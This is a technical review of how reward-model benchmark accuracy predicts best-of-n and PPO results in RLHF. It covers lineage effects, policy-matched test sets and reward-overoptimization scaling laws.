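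| Runs 1–9 | 76.2–85.9 | 65.9–69.1 | 57.5–61.6 | 59.5–63.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama-based (13–15) | 88.6–89.3 | 70.1–71.2 | 63.7–64.6 | 63.2–63.5 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Skywork data only (16–17) | 87.1–88.3 | 66.1–67.3 | 59.3–59.5 | 61.0–61.1 | 57.0–58.5 |

The Llama-based models lead on every measure except human votes, where they are level with the best of runs 1 to 9. The problem is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar to RewardBench 2, such as its pool of responses. The two Skywork-only models score above all nine same-lineage models in runs 1 to 9 on RewardBench, but within the range of those nine on RM-Bench and PPE.

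### Best-of-16 on the starting policy's responses

The best-of-16 column comes from a larger experiment with 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and graded the selected responses as if they were the policy's answers. The seven tasks cover school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), code (HumanEval+), precise instructions (IFEval), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), little-known facts (PopQA) and open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2).

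Across the 113 reward models, the average best-of-16 score correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with best-of-16 results, and Math was especially informative about the mathematics and coding tasks. Focus and Ties were less predictive, since none of the seven tasks directly tests the skills they measure. As with the 17 models, the wide range of scores helps raise the correlation, so 0.87 probably overstates how well the benchmark distinguishes between two good reward models.

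The three Llama-based reward models scored highest of the 17 in this test, at 54.7 to 56.4, followed by run 2 at 53.8. Yet they did worst in PPO, apart from the deliberately bad reward models. All the candidates came from the policy that PPO would start from, so the common objection that static benchmarks use responses written by other models doesn't apply here. A developer who had labelled samples from that policy and picked the reward model that chose best among them would very likely have picked one of these three.

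However, the two tests differ in their prompts as well as in whether the reward model is used for selection or training. In best-of-16, a reward model scores answers to the test questions themselves. In PPO, it scores answers to prompts from the Tulu preference data, and the policy has to apply what it learns to the test questions. The Llama-based models could be good judges on the test questions and poor judges on the Tulu prompts. Run 15 makes this unlikely, because its reward model was trained on the dataset that supplied the PPO prompts.

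The PPO and best-of-16 evaluations share most of their tasks. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the evaluation suite, lists twelve development tasks. Malik and colleagues excluded two of them from the PPO average, and any nine of the remaining ten include at least six of the seven best-of-16 tasks. The other PPO tasks test general knowledge, resistance to common misconceptions, and safety. The two columns use different scales, but a difference of one or two tasks is unlikely to move three reward models from the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

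A more plausible cause is that PPO changes the responses the policy writes, while best-of-16 only chooses among the starting policy's responses. If a reward model greatly overrates a kind of response that the starting policy produces once in a thousand attempts, sixteen samples will include one less than 2% of the time, so the error will hardly affect the best-of-16 score. PPO samples the policy hundreds of thousands of times and makes high-scoring responses more common, so it can make the overrated kind frequent. The 17 runs are consistent with this account but do not confirm it, because Malik and colleagues did not publish the reward models' accuracy on the policies' later outputs.

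Unlike the Llama-based reward models, the two Skywork-only models did poorly in best-of-n as well as in PPO. The caption to the PPO results groups them with the Llama-based models as doing well in best-of-n and badly in PPO, but their best-of-16 scores are 50.0 and 49.2. Eight of the nine models in runs 1 to 9 scored higher than both, and one of the models trained on flipped labels scored higher than run 17. Testing the Skywork-only models on samples from the starting policy would have given a useful warning of their poor PPO results.

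The benchmark's separate domain scores would also have given one. The Skywork reward model in run 16 scores 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on Factuality, while the best Tulu-based model trained only on Tulu data scores 71.3% and 74.3%. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, so the Skywork model's lead on Focus more than makes up for its weakness on Factuality, even though Factuality is the most informative domain about the seven tasks and Focus is not very informative.

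Malik and colleagues attribute the poorer PPO results of these two models to the mismatch between their training prompts and the PPO prompts. They may be right, but the Skywork data is also less than a third of the size of the Tulu data and has different responses and labels, so the runs do not isolate the effect of the prompts. The Skywork data does no harm when combined with the Tulu data. Run 2 used both, with the same settings as run 17, and its policy reached 60.4.

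### Other explanations for the Llama-based results

Differences in training data can't explain why the Llama-based reward models led to lower policy scores. Runs 4, 7 and 15 all used the Tulu data for one epoch at the same learning rate. The two Tulu-based reward models produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, and the Llama-based one produced a policy that scored 56.4. Runs 2, 13 and 14 form a second matched set, trained on both datasets, in which the policy scored 60.4 with the Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 with the Llama-based ones.

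With so few runs, some of the differences could be due to chance. Runs 4 and 7 have identical settings in the published table, as do runs 13 and 14. The policies differ by 0.8 points in the first pair and 1.3 in the second, which roughly indicates how much results vary when the whole procedure is repeated. Runs 1 to 9 span only 1.2 points, so the order of those nine policies means very little. But the average gap between them and the three Llama-based runs is 4.5 points. If the base model made no difference, those three runs would take the bottom three of twelve places by luck once in 220 times, so chance is a poor explanation. Still, the experiment used a single policy and a single alternative base model, so the result may be specific to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and not apply to lineage in general.

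The PPO settings are harder to rule out. If training could optimize the PPO objective perfectly, the resulting policy would be

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Reward models differ in how widely they spread their scores, and a coefficient of 0.05 could restrain the policy properly with one reward model and far too little with another. The value was not tuned for the Llama-based models. Ai2 lists the same coefficient for a model from its older Tulu 2.5 experiments.

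Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a coefficient of 0.0325, and the gap remained. Lowering the coefficient to this value is equivalent to multiplying the rewards by about 1.5. It lets the policy move further from its starting point, which would have helped if the original penalty had been too strict. If the policy was instead exploiting errors in the reward model, a larger coefficient might have helped, but they report no run with one. Poor PPO results at these two values can also have quite different causes. In an early comparison in *Tulu 3*, PPO with reward models trained on an older dataset, UltraFeedback, produced averages of 55.5 and 54.5, slightly below the starting model's 55.7.

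Another possibility is that the reward model also served as the starting point for the value network in these runs. PPO uses this additional network to predict the reward that an unfinished response will eventually receive. PPO then raises or lowers the probability of each token depending on whether the result was better or worse than predicted. Developers often start the value network as a copy of the reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) recommends this because it gives the policy better updates early on and reduces drift. Ai2 did the same in the final stage of Tulu 3, where the rewards came from automatic checks of the answers. In its trials on GSM8K, a value network that started from a reward model worked better than one that started from the policy.

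Malik and colleagues don't say how they initialized the value network in the 17 runs, and Ai2's documentation of its PPO code doesn't include this detail. If they followed Ai2's usual practice, the value network in runs 13 to 15 was also Llama-based. The low PPO scores might then come from the value network's bad predictions about unfinished responses, while the reward model scored finished ones accurately. In that case, no test of the reward model's accuracy could have predicted the low scores, whichever policy had written the responses.

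In a long response, PPO's updates to most tokens can depend almost entirely on the value network. PPO credits each token with the changes in the value network's predicted reward that follow it, and gives less weight to later changes. At the setting that *Tulu 3* lists, the weight shrinks by 5% per token. The reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response, so it has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, in the update to a token 100 places earlier.

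However, a bad start may not matter for long. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a value network that starts from an ordinary reward model becomes accurate within 20 to 30 training steps. That is roughly 2% of a run with the *Tulu 3* settings for training against a reward model, which has about 1,340 steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* also reports that freezing the policy for 25 steps while the value network caught up gave clearly worse results than ordinary PPO, which suggests that early errors in the value network do limited lasting damage. Neither finding concerns a value network from another lineage, which might take longer to adapt. Repeating run 15 with the Llama-based reward model for the scores and a Tulu-based value network could settle the matter. If the policy reached about 60, the original value network was at fault.

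A formatting mismatch would produce the same pattern. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins, and the Tulu and Llama Instruct models use different ones. If the PPO code passed the policy's tokens to the reward model unchanged, a Llama-based reward model might have scored responses in an unfamiliar format during PPO, but scored the same responses in a familiar format in the best-of-16 test. Its accuracy would then fall only in PPO. Scoring one set of responses in both formats would be a quick way to check this before a two-day training run.

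### Reward models' preference for their own base model

Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer responses from their own lineage, which suggests a more specific reason why lineage might matter in PPO. A reward model's input doesn't include which model wrote the response, so the preference must come from features of the text, such as phrasing or layout. These features vary from one sample to the next, so their effect may not cancel out in training as a fixed bonus for every response by a given model would.

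A Llama-based reward model would then give somewhat higher scores to Tulu responses that resemble Llama's, and PPO would push the policy toward such responses. A Tulu-based reward model would largely favour features that the policy's responses already have, which would keep the policy near its starting point, much as the KL penalty does.

Resembling Llama 3.1 8B Instruct should not be a disadvantage in itself, though. In the scores reported in *Tulu 3*, that model averages at least 57.2 on any nine of the ten tasks that remain after the two exclusions, higher than all three policies trained with Llama-based reward models. So the preference would explain the poor results only if the policy learned superficial features of Llama's writing without the abilities behind them. The preference that Malik and colleagues measured was also small, and the Llama-based reward models still chose well among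 the starting policy's responses. The preference could contribute to the gap, but the 17 runs provide no direct evidence that it does.

All nine reward models in runs 1 to 9 shared a lineage with the policy, and all nine produced good policies. *Verification Mirage* found that models are lenient towards their own errors, which could have made a shared lineage a handicap, but any harm from this was smaller than the benefit in these runs. The reward model also does not need to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Runs 1 and 3 used a later Tulu model, and their policies finished within half a point of the average for the nine.

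### Reusing the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to reuse the recipe of the top reward model on a benchmark rather than download the model itself. The recipe is the preference data and training settings, which developers would apply to a model from their own policy's lineage. Run 2 is in effect a test of this advice, because it applies the recipe of runs 13 and 14 to Tulu 3 8B SFT. Its reward model scored 68% on RewardBench 2, down from about 72% in those runs, but the trained policy's average rose from about 55 to 60.4.

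Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours per epoch to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters, about a twelfth of what a single PPO run took. However, the developer needs access to the preference data, and many of the strongest models on RewardBench 2 are proprietary language models acting as judges, whose training recipes are not public.

The evidence for the advice is stronger on the base model than on the recipe. Changing the base model made a difference of several points in both matched comparisons. The choice of recipe mattered much less once the base model was right and the training data included the Tulu pairs. Runs 8 and 9 used a learning rate that considerably lowered their benchmark scores, but their policies were as good as any. A developer who follows the advice on the base model could therefore use a mediocre recipe and lose little in PPO. For best-of-n, both the recipe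 and the base model matter, and the top-scoring models on the benchmark are a reasonable choice even if they come from another lineage.

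## A direct test of sampling benchmark responses from the policy

Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 test used the starting policy's own responses and still failed to predict PPO results, but its prompts also differed from those used in PPO. Wen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, keeping the reward models, prompts and optimized policies fixed and changing only which model wrote the test responses. If Razin and colleagues' warning about benchmark responses applies here, accuracy should predict training results best when the policy wrote the test responses.

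### Ten reward models, each serving as gold

Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets into about 112,000 examples. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping the labels of a different share of the training pairs for each model. Each model serves in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gives 90 combinations. Accuracy here means the share of test pairs that a reward model and the gold model put in the same order, so the experiment needs no human labels.

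The policy is also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For best-of-n, each reward model chose among 1,280 responses to each of the 2,733 prompts in RewardBench, which took about 35 million scorings. For PPO, Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero.

They wanted to predict policy regret, the gold reward that a developer loses by optimizing for an imperfect reward model instead of the gold one. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so they estimate regret with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

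$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r^*(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r^*(x,y)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r^*(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r^*(x,y)]}$$

Here $r^*$ is the gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized for the imperfect reward model, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized for the gold reward with the same settings. Suppose the average gold reward starts at 1, reaches 3 when the policy trains on the gold reward, and reaches 2.5 when it trains on the imperfect one. The NDR is (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.75. Despite the name, a high ratio is good. A value of 1 means no regret, 0 means optimization did not improve the policy, and a negative value means optimization made it worse.

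With one model as gold, the other nine have a ranking by accuracy and another by NDR. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Wen and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is closer to a developer's problem of choosing one reward model. To compute it, they take the reward model with the highest accuracy, find its policy's place in the NDR ranking, and average one divided by that place. Picking one of nine reward models at random would give about 0.31.

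### Responses from the policy and from other models

Accuracy on RewardBench's original responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 with the NDR for best-of-n and 0.610 with the NDR for PPO. Wen and colleagues then built four new test sets on the same prompts, each with responses from a single model.

| Author of the test responses | Best-of-n, Spearman | PPO, Spearman | Best-of-n, reciprocal rank | PPO, reciprocal rank |
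|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mixture | 0.753 | 0.610 | 0.633 | 0.517 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the policy) | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 | 0.598 ± 0.080 | 0.551 ± 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 | 0.579 ± 0.079 | 0.573 ± 0.073 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 | 0.529 ± 0.074 | 0.599 ± 0.060 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 | 0.658 ± 0.075 | 0.517 ± 0.068 |

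The policy's own responses gave the lowest Spearman correlation in the table for best-of-n and the highest for PPO, though the PPO correlation was only 0.038 above RewardBench's. Wen and colleagues conclude that matching the responses to the policy does not consistently help and may not be necessary for a strong correlation.

The best-of-n result is more surprising, because the test responses and the 1,280 candidates come from the same unchanged model, which is the closest match possible. But best-of-n uses only the top-scoring candidate, and only about one in 640 random pairs of samples includes a response from the top 1/1,280 of the distribution. The matched test set therefore contains very few of the responses that best-of-n would select.

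The PPO column is more compatible with a benefit. The policy's test set ranks first of the four single-model sets, but this would happen by chance one time in four, so it is weak evidence. The ± figures come from drawing each test set 64 times and don't include variation between training runs, which may be large. In an appendix on the KL penalty, Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.484 for PPO with zero penalty and the same reward models, compared with 0.610 in the main experiment. They do not explain the difference, which is more than three times the gain from matching. So the experiment rules out a large, reliable benefit for this set of reward models, but it could easily have missed a modest one in PPO.

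The policy's responses differ from RewardBench's both in which model wrote them and in the quality gaps between paired responses. Comparing the four single-model sets with each other is therefore fairer, and the largest difference in Spearman correlation among them is 0.059 for best-of-n and 0.121 for PPO.

### Quality rank and the number of responses

The correlations still varied from one author to another, so Wen and colleagues tested whether response quality was another cause. They collected several responses per prompt, sorted them by gold reward and divided them into bins. They then drew the better response of each pair from one bin and the worse response from another, and measured how well accuracy on each combination of bins predicted the NDR.

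For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the better response came from the middle ranks and the worse one from the low ranks. For PPO, it was most predictive when the better response came from the high ranks and the worse one from the middle ranks. Wen and colleagues found that a response's rank affected the correlation more than which model wrote it, and they recommend pairing a response of average rank with another at a suitable distance in rank.

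The PPO pattern makes sense if training succeeds, because an improving policy writes fewer bad responses, so the reward model increasingly has to tell good ones from middling ones. The best-of-n pattern is harder to explain, because choosing well from 1,280 candidates would seem to depend on telling the best few apart. Perhaps the damaging mistakes are poor responses that get a very high score, and a reward model prone to those also confuses low with middle ranks in ordinary pairs. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference only to the general characteristics of the two algorithms.

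A developer who builds a policy-matched test set would therefore do better to choose pairs by rank than at random. However, this requires a rough ordering of the samples first, which the gold reward provided in the experiment without extra work.

Using more responses per prompt also helped. With two responses, the Spearman correlation was 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five responses, which make ten pairs, it rose to 0.656 and 0.671. The spread across resampled test sets also fell by more than half, so part of the benefit is a steadier measurement. The gain also appeared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy.

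Five responses also allow measures other than pairwise accuracy. The best overall was Chatterjee's ξ, a rank correlation that Sourav Chatterjee proposed in 2020, which reached 0.677 and 0.688. To compute it, sort the $N$ responses by gold reward, write down the rank $R_i$ that the reward model gives each one, and add up the jumps between neighbours:

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |R_{i+1} - R_i|}{N^2 - 1}$$

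If a reward model ranks five responses in the gold order, there are four jumps of one rank each, so ξ is 0.5. A reward model that ranks them in the reverse order also gets 0.5. This may not matter if all the reward models are better than chance, but a developer should also check accuracy.

A small version of best-of-n, in which the reward model picks one of the five test responses, did no better than the ordinary rank correlations (0.666 and 0.670). Calibration error, which LeVine and colleagues measured alongside accuracy, was almost useless here, with correlations of 0.173 and 0.063.

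Labelling five responses takes more work than labelling two, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets that required equal labelling effort. When they fixed the total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They also tried fixing the number of pairwise judgements instead and simulating annotators who sometimes choose the worse response. More responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, but not consistently for PPO.

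### Changing the prompts

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on one category of RewardBench prompts and the NDR on another. The table gives the Spearman correlations between accuracy and the NDR.

| NDR measured on | Best-of-n, accuracy on the same category | Best-of-n, accuracy on the others | PPO, accuracy on the same category | PPO, accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.557–0.682 | 0.349 | 0.192–0.611 |
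| Chat Hard | 0.682 | 0.493–0.655 | 0.484 | 0.202–0.576 |
| Code | 0.717 | 0.456–0.646 | 0.527 | 0.371–0.459 |
| Math | 0.610 | 0.244–0.343 | 0.145 | 0.185–0.313 |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.497–0.705 | 0.533 | 0.332–0.521 |

Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted best-of-n performance on mathematics about twice as well as accuracy on any other category did. Changing the source of the responses never had as large an effect. A developer who can match either the prompts or the source of the responses for best-of-n, but not both, should probably match the prompts, at least for specialized tasks. Chat was the exception. Accuracy on every other category predicted best-of-n performance on Chat better than accuracy on Chat itself did, perhaps because many of the Chat pairs are so easy that they don't distinguish between the reward models.

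Matching the category did not work reliably in PPO, where accuracy on mathematics was the worst predictor of the result on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during training. A policy has one set of weights, so what it learns from safety prompts can change how it answers mathematics problems. Best-of-n avoids this because it treats each prompt separately.

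They also had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts. This hardly affected the correlation for best-of-n, but the correlation for PPO weakened steadily as the share grew. The rewording was supposed to preserve the prompts' meaning, so the weakening is odd, and it is another reason to treat the PPO correlations as fragile.

### Limits of the experiment

Random label flips make reward models noisier without teaching them to favour any particular kind of response. In the noise model of the first section, matching could not improve a ranking of reward models that differ only in this way. Wen and colleagues' data depart somewhat from the noise model, which predicts a nearly straight line, because they contain outliers. But the experiment mostly compares reward models with different amounts of noise, while the argument for matching concerns blind spots, which are errors that a reward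 model makes on one policy's outputs and not on a benchmark's.

The gold reward makes blind spots even harder to find. All ten models start from the same base and train on the same prompts and responses, so they probably share many biases. If all ten overrate long answers, the gold model does too. A policy that learns to pad its answers will then have an NDR close to 1, and no choice of test responses could reveal the mistake. In half of the 90 combinations, the gold model is also noisier than the reward model being tested, so the better model's measured accuracy falls when it disagrees with the worse one.

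Every reward model in the main experiment also shares its base model with the policy. The experiment therefore doesn't test reward models of a different lineage, which produced the largest failures in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

An appendix tests reward models that differ in other ways, though it uses only best-of-n and does not repeat the comparison of response authors. One set contains Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Another contains models trained on between one tenth and all of the data. Accuracy predicted regret considerably less well in the set with different amounts of data. Wen and colleagues suggest that those models were too similar in accuracy, as is often the case when developers choose among good reward models. *R-Align* reports a similar result for generative reward models. Their accuracy on one benchmark was between 73% and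 76%, and its Pearson correlation with RLHF results was 0.366, compared with 0.64 for PPO in Wen and colleagues' main experiment.

For PPO, the matched responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training, so they matched the policy only at the start. Without a KL penalty, the policy could then move far from that starting point. A penalty would keep it closer, so the responses should stay relevant for longer. Wen and colleagues tested penalties only with RewardBench's original responses. A penalty of 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' runs, raised the Spearman correlation from 0.484 to 0.669 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.516 to 0.396, not far above guessing. Accuracy therefore became better at ranking the reward models overall but worse at identifying the best one.

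The result also applies only to test data. In *Chasing the Tail*, training a reward model on the policy's own pairs worked better than training it on a stronger model's pairs. Training on both raised the win rate further, to 30.7%, but barely changed the HealthBench score.

### Public reward models on mathematics problems

The closest later experiment, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), avoids several of these limits. It tested 14 public reward models from different developers, with different base models and training data. The policies were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a mathematics model, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The experiment used 500 competition problems with known answers, so it did not need another reward model to supply the ground truth.

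For each reward model, they ran best-of-n on up to 1,024 of the policy's own samples per problem and computed a degree of overoptimization, which is how far the reward model's score and the true accuracy diverge as n grows. They then checked which fixed test sets predicted the degree of overoptimization. The table covers test sets whose correct solutions GPT-4o had rewritten step by step. It gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimization that scores on a test set account for.

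| Source of the wrong solutions | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.497 | 0.399 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.683 | 0.453 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.752 | 0.544 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.703 | 0.546 |
| One from a mixture of models | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| Three from the mixture | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| Nine from the mixture | 0.936 | 0.804 |

This agrees with Wen and colleagues that several responses per prompt are better than two, and with their best-of-n result, in which RewardBench's mixture of sources did better than any single source. The choice of source mattered a good deal for these reward models, but none of the four single sources is the policy, so we can't tell from the table whether the policy's own solutions would have beaten the mixture.

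Wen and colleagues' ten models probably lacked the differing preferences for length and style that reward models show on test sets with human-written correct solutions. Accuracy on RewardBench's own mathematics pairs had an r² of at most 0.032 with the degree of overoptimization. The human solutions average 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones, so a preference for a certain length or style can decide the comparison. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions, a small OpenAssistant reward model's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2%, while GRM-llama3-8B's rose from 89.3% to 98.6%. Reward models that differ only in independent noise would not move in opposite directions like this.

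Kim and colleagues also ran PPO, with a KL penalty, and their published scores allow a rough comparison between a measure based on the policy's samples and fixed test sets. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine of the reward models. Across those nine, the degree of overoptimization has an r² of 0.82 with the trained policy's score. A fixed test set with three right and three wrong solutions per problem, all from the mixture of models, also has an r² of 0.82, even though Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote none of the solutions. The RewardBench pairs have an r² of 0.25.

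However, two very weak reward models account for much of that agreement. Without them, the r² is 0.57 for the measure based on the policy's samples and 0.42 for the fixed set, and with seven reward models that difference means little. The trained policies also scored between 25.2% and 29.4%, a narrow range given that each score has a standard error of about two points. The two best policies were trained with InternLM2 reward models, which do not share the policy's lineage, but they beat the best policy trained with a Llama-based reward model by less than a point.

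Kim and colleagues' experiment could be extended to test policy matching directly. They already have up to 1,024 solutions per problem from each policy, and known answers to check them against. Pairing right with wrong solutions from the same policy would give a policy-matched test set without new sampling or human labelling, and its r² could be added to the table beside those of the other sources. Unlike Wen and colleagues' test, this one would include reward models with different biases and a ground truth that doesn't share them.

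## Best-of-n and PPO: errors on outputs chosen for high reward

A test set drawn from the policy's own outputs is normally a random sample, but best-of-n and PPO favour responses with high scores. The reward model scores those responses too high on average, even if its errors average zero on random samples.

### What the best of 16 gains

The noise model from the first section gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If true quality and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, pairwise accuracy on random samples is 75% and scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.50 points above an average response.

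Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a gain is real. With score $r$ and true quality $q$ both measured from their averages,

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal spreads, half of the 2.5-point gain in reward is error. True quality rises by only 1.25 points, compared with 1.77 for a perfect selector.

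The reward model is also less accurate when it compares responses chosen for high reward. If we take the highest-scoring response from each of two separate batches of 16, the reward model picks the better of the two about 66% of the time, compared with 75% for random pairs. Accuracy drops because the two chosen responses have closer scores than two random responses, while each score predicts true quality with the same uncertainty as before.

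Noise alone still doesn't change which reward model is the better choice. With half the noise, the best of 16 gains 1.58 points in true quality. True quality also keeps rising as n grows. Gao and colleagues point out that if noise were the only factor, the gold reward would always rise with the score. Overoptimization therefore requires either errors with a more extreme distribution or systematic errors that matter more as the outputs change.

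### How far each method moves from the starting policy

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula. Rank all the responses the policy could give to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random response is equally likely to have any $u$. The winner of n has density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other n − 1 responses must all rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

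$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This assumes that ties in score are rare. The result doesn't depend on the reward model, so a good one and a useless one move the distribution equally far. At n = 16 the divergence is about 1.84 nats, and it grows slowly from there. The other columns use the noise model with equal spreads:

| n | KL divergence, nats | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | Gain with a perfect selector |
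|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The density $nu^{n-1}$ is at most n, so best-of-n can make a kind of response at most n times as common as it is under the starting policy. If the starting policy uses a phrase in one of every million responses, best-of-1,000 will return it in at most one of every thousand.

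PPO has no such limit. If an error adds $b$ points to every response with a certain phrase, and the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the score, maximizing the PPO objective would multiply the odds of the phrase by $e^{b/\lambda}$. With the two-point error from the first section and a KL coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, that factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the one-in-a-million phrase would end up in 99.8% of responses. A test set of 1,000 random pairs from the starting policy would have about a 0.2% chance of including the phrase.

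A real run may never get that far, because PPO can reinforce only what the policy produces. But PPO doesn't have to find the phrase in a single step. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a search close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy that becomes slightly more apologetic in one round will produce some still more apologetic responses in the next. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) illustrates overoptimization with this case, in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

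*Chasing the Tail* reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of the PPO objective. Because the weight on a response grows exponentially with its reward, errors on high-reward responses affect the result far more than errors on low-reward ones. A reward model with errors on high-reward responses can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the policy's win rate collapses as the divergence grows. The paper also argues that a reward model can guide reinforcement learning well if it ranks the best outputs correctly. If so, accuracy on random samples can overstate or understate a reward model's usefulness in training, because it mostly reflects ordinary responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a two-point example in which the reward looks predictive on the training data but RLHF still lowers the true acceptance rate.

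The problem also occurs in robotics. *CriticHack* (2026) studies a reward model that judges robots from images, under both PPO and a selector that leaves the policy unchanged. Static evaluation did not reveal the reward model's errors on the cases that optimization made more common.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that established how overoptimization is usually measured. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. This model came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models with RLHF. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized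 the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

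The two methods have separate values of $\alpha$, which mainly sets the early gain, and $\beta$, which sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still predicted the results accurately up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at the start, which can't be right, but they chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

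Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, so the policy could be optimized further before the gold reward fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, but training on 8,000 different comparisons was much better.

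Gao and colleagues tested their proxies on held-out pairs that amount to a policy-matched test set of random samples. They expected two proxies with the same loss on those pairs to be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this at best-of-1,000. This gives some support for testing on random samples, but the result concerns best-of-n, and the proxies differed only in size and amount of data. Proxies trained on different kinds of data could have the same loss but quite different systematic errors.

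PPO can move further from the initial policy than best-of-n, but a greater KL divergence under PPO isn't by itself a sign of worse overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and for the same amount of overoptimization. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak in gold reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

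Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses that are unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers for this reason. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early and did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, although they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

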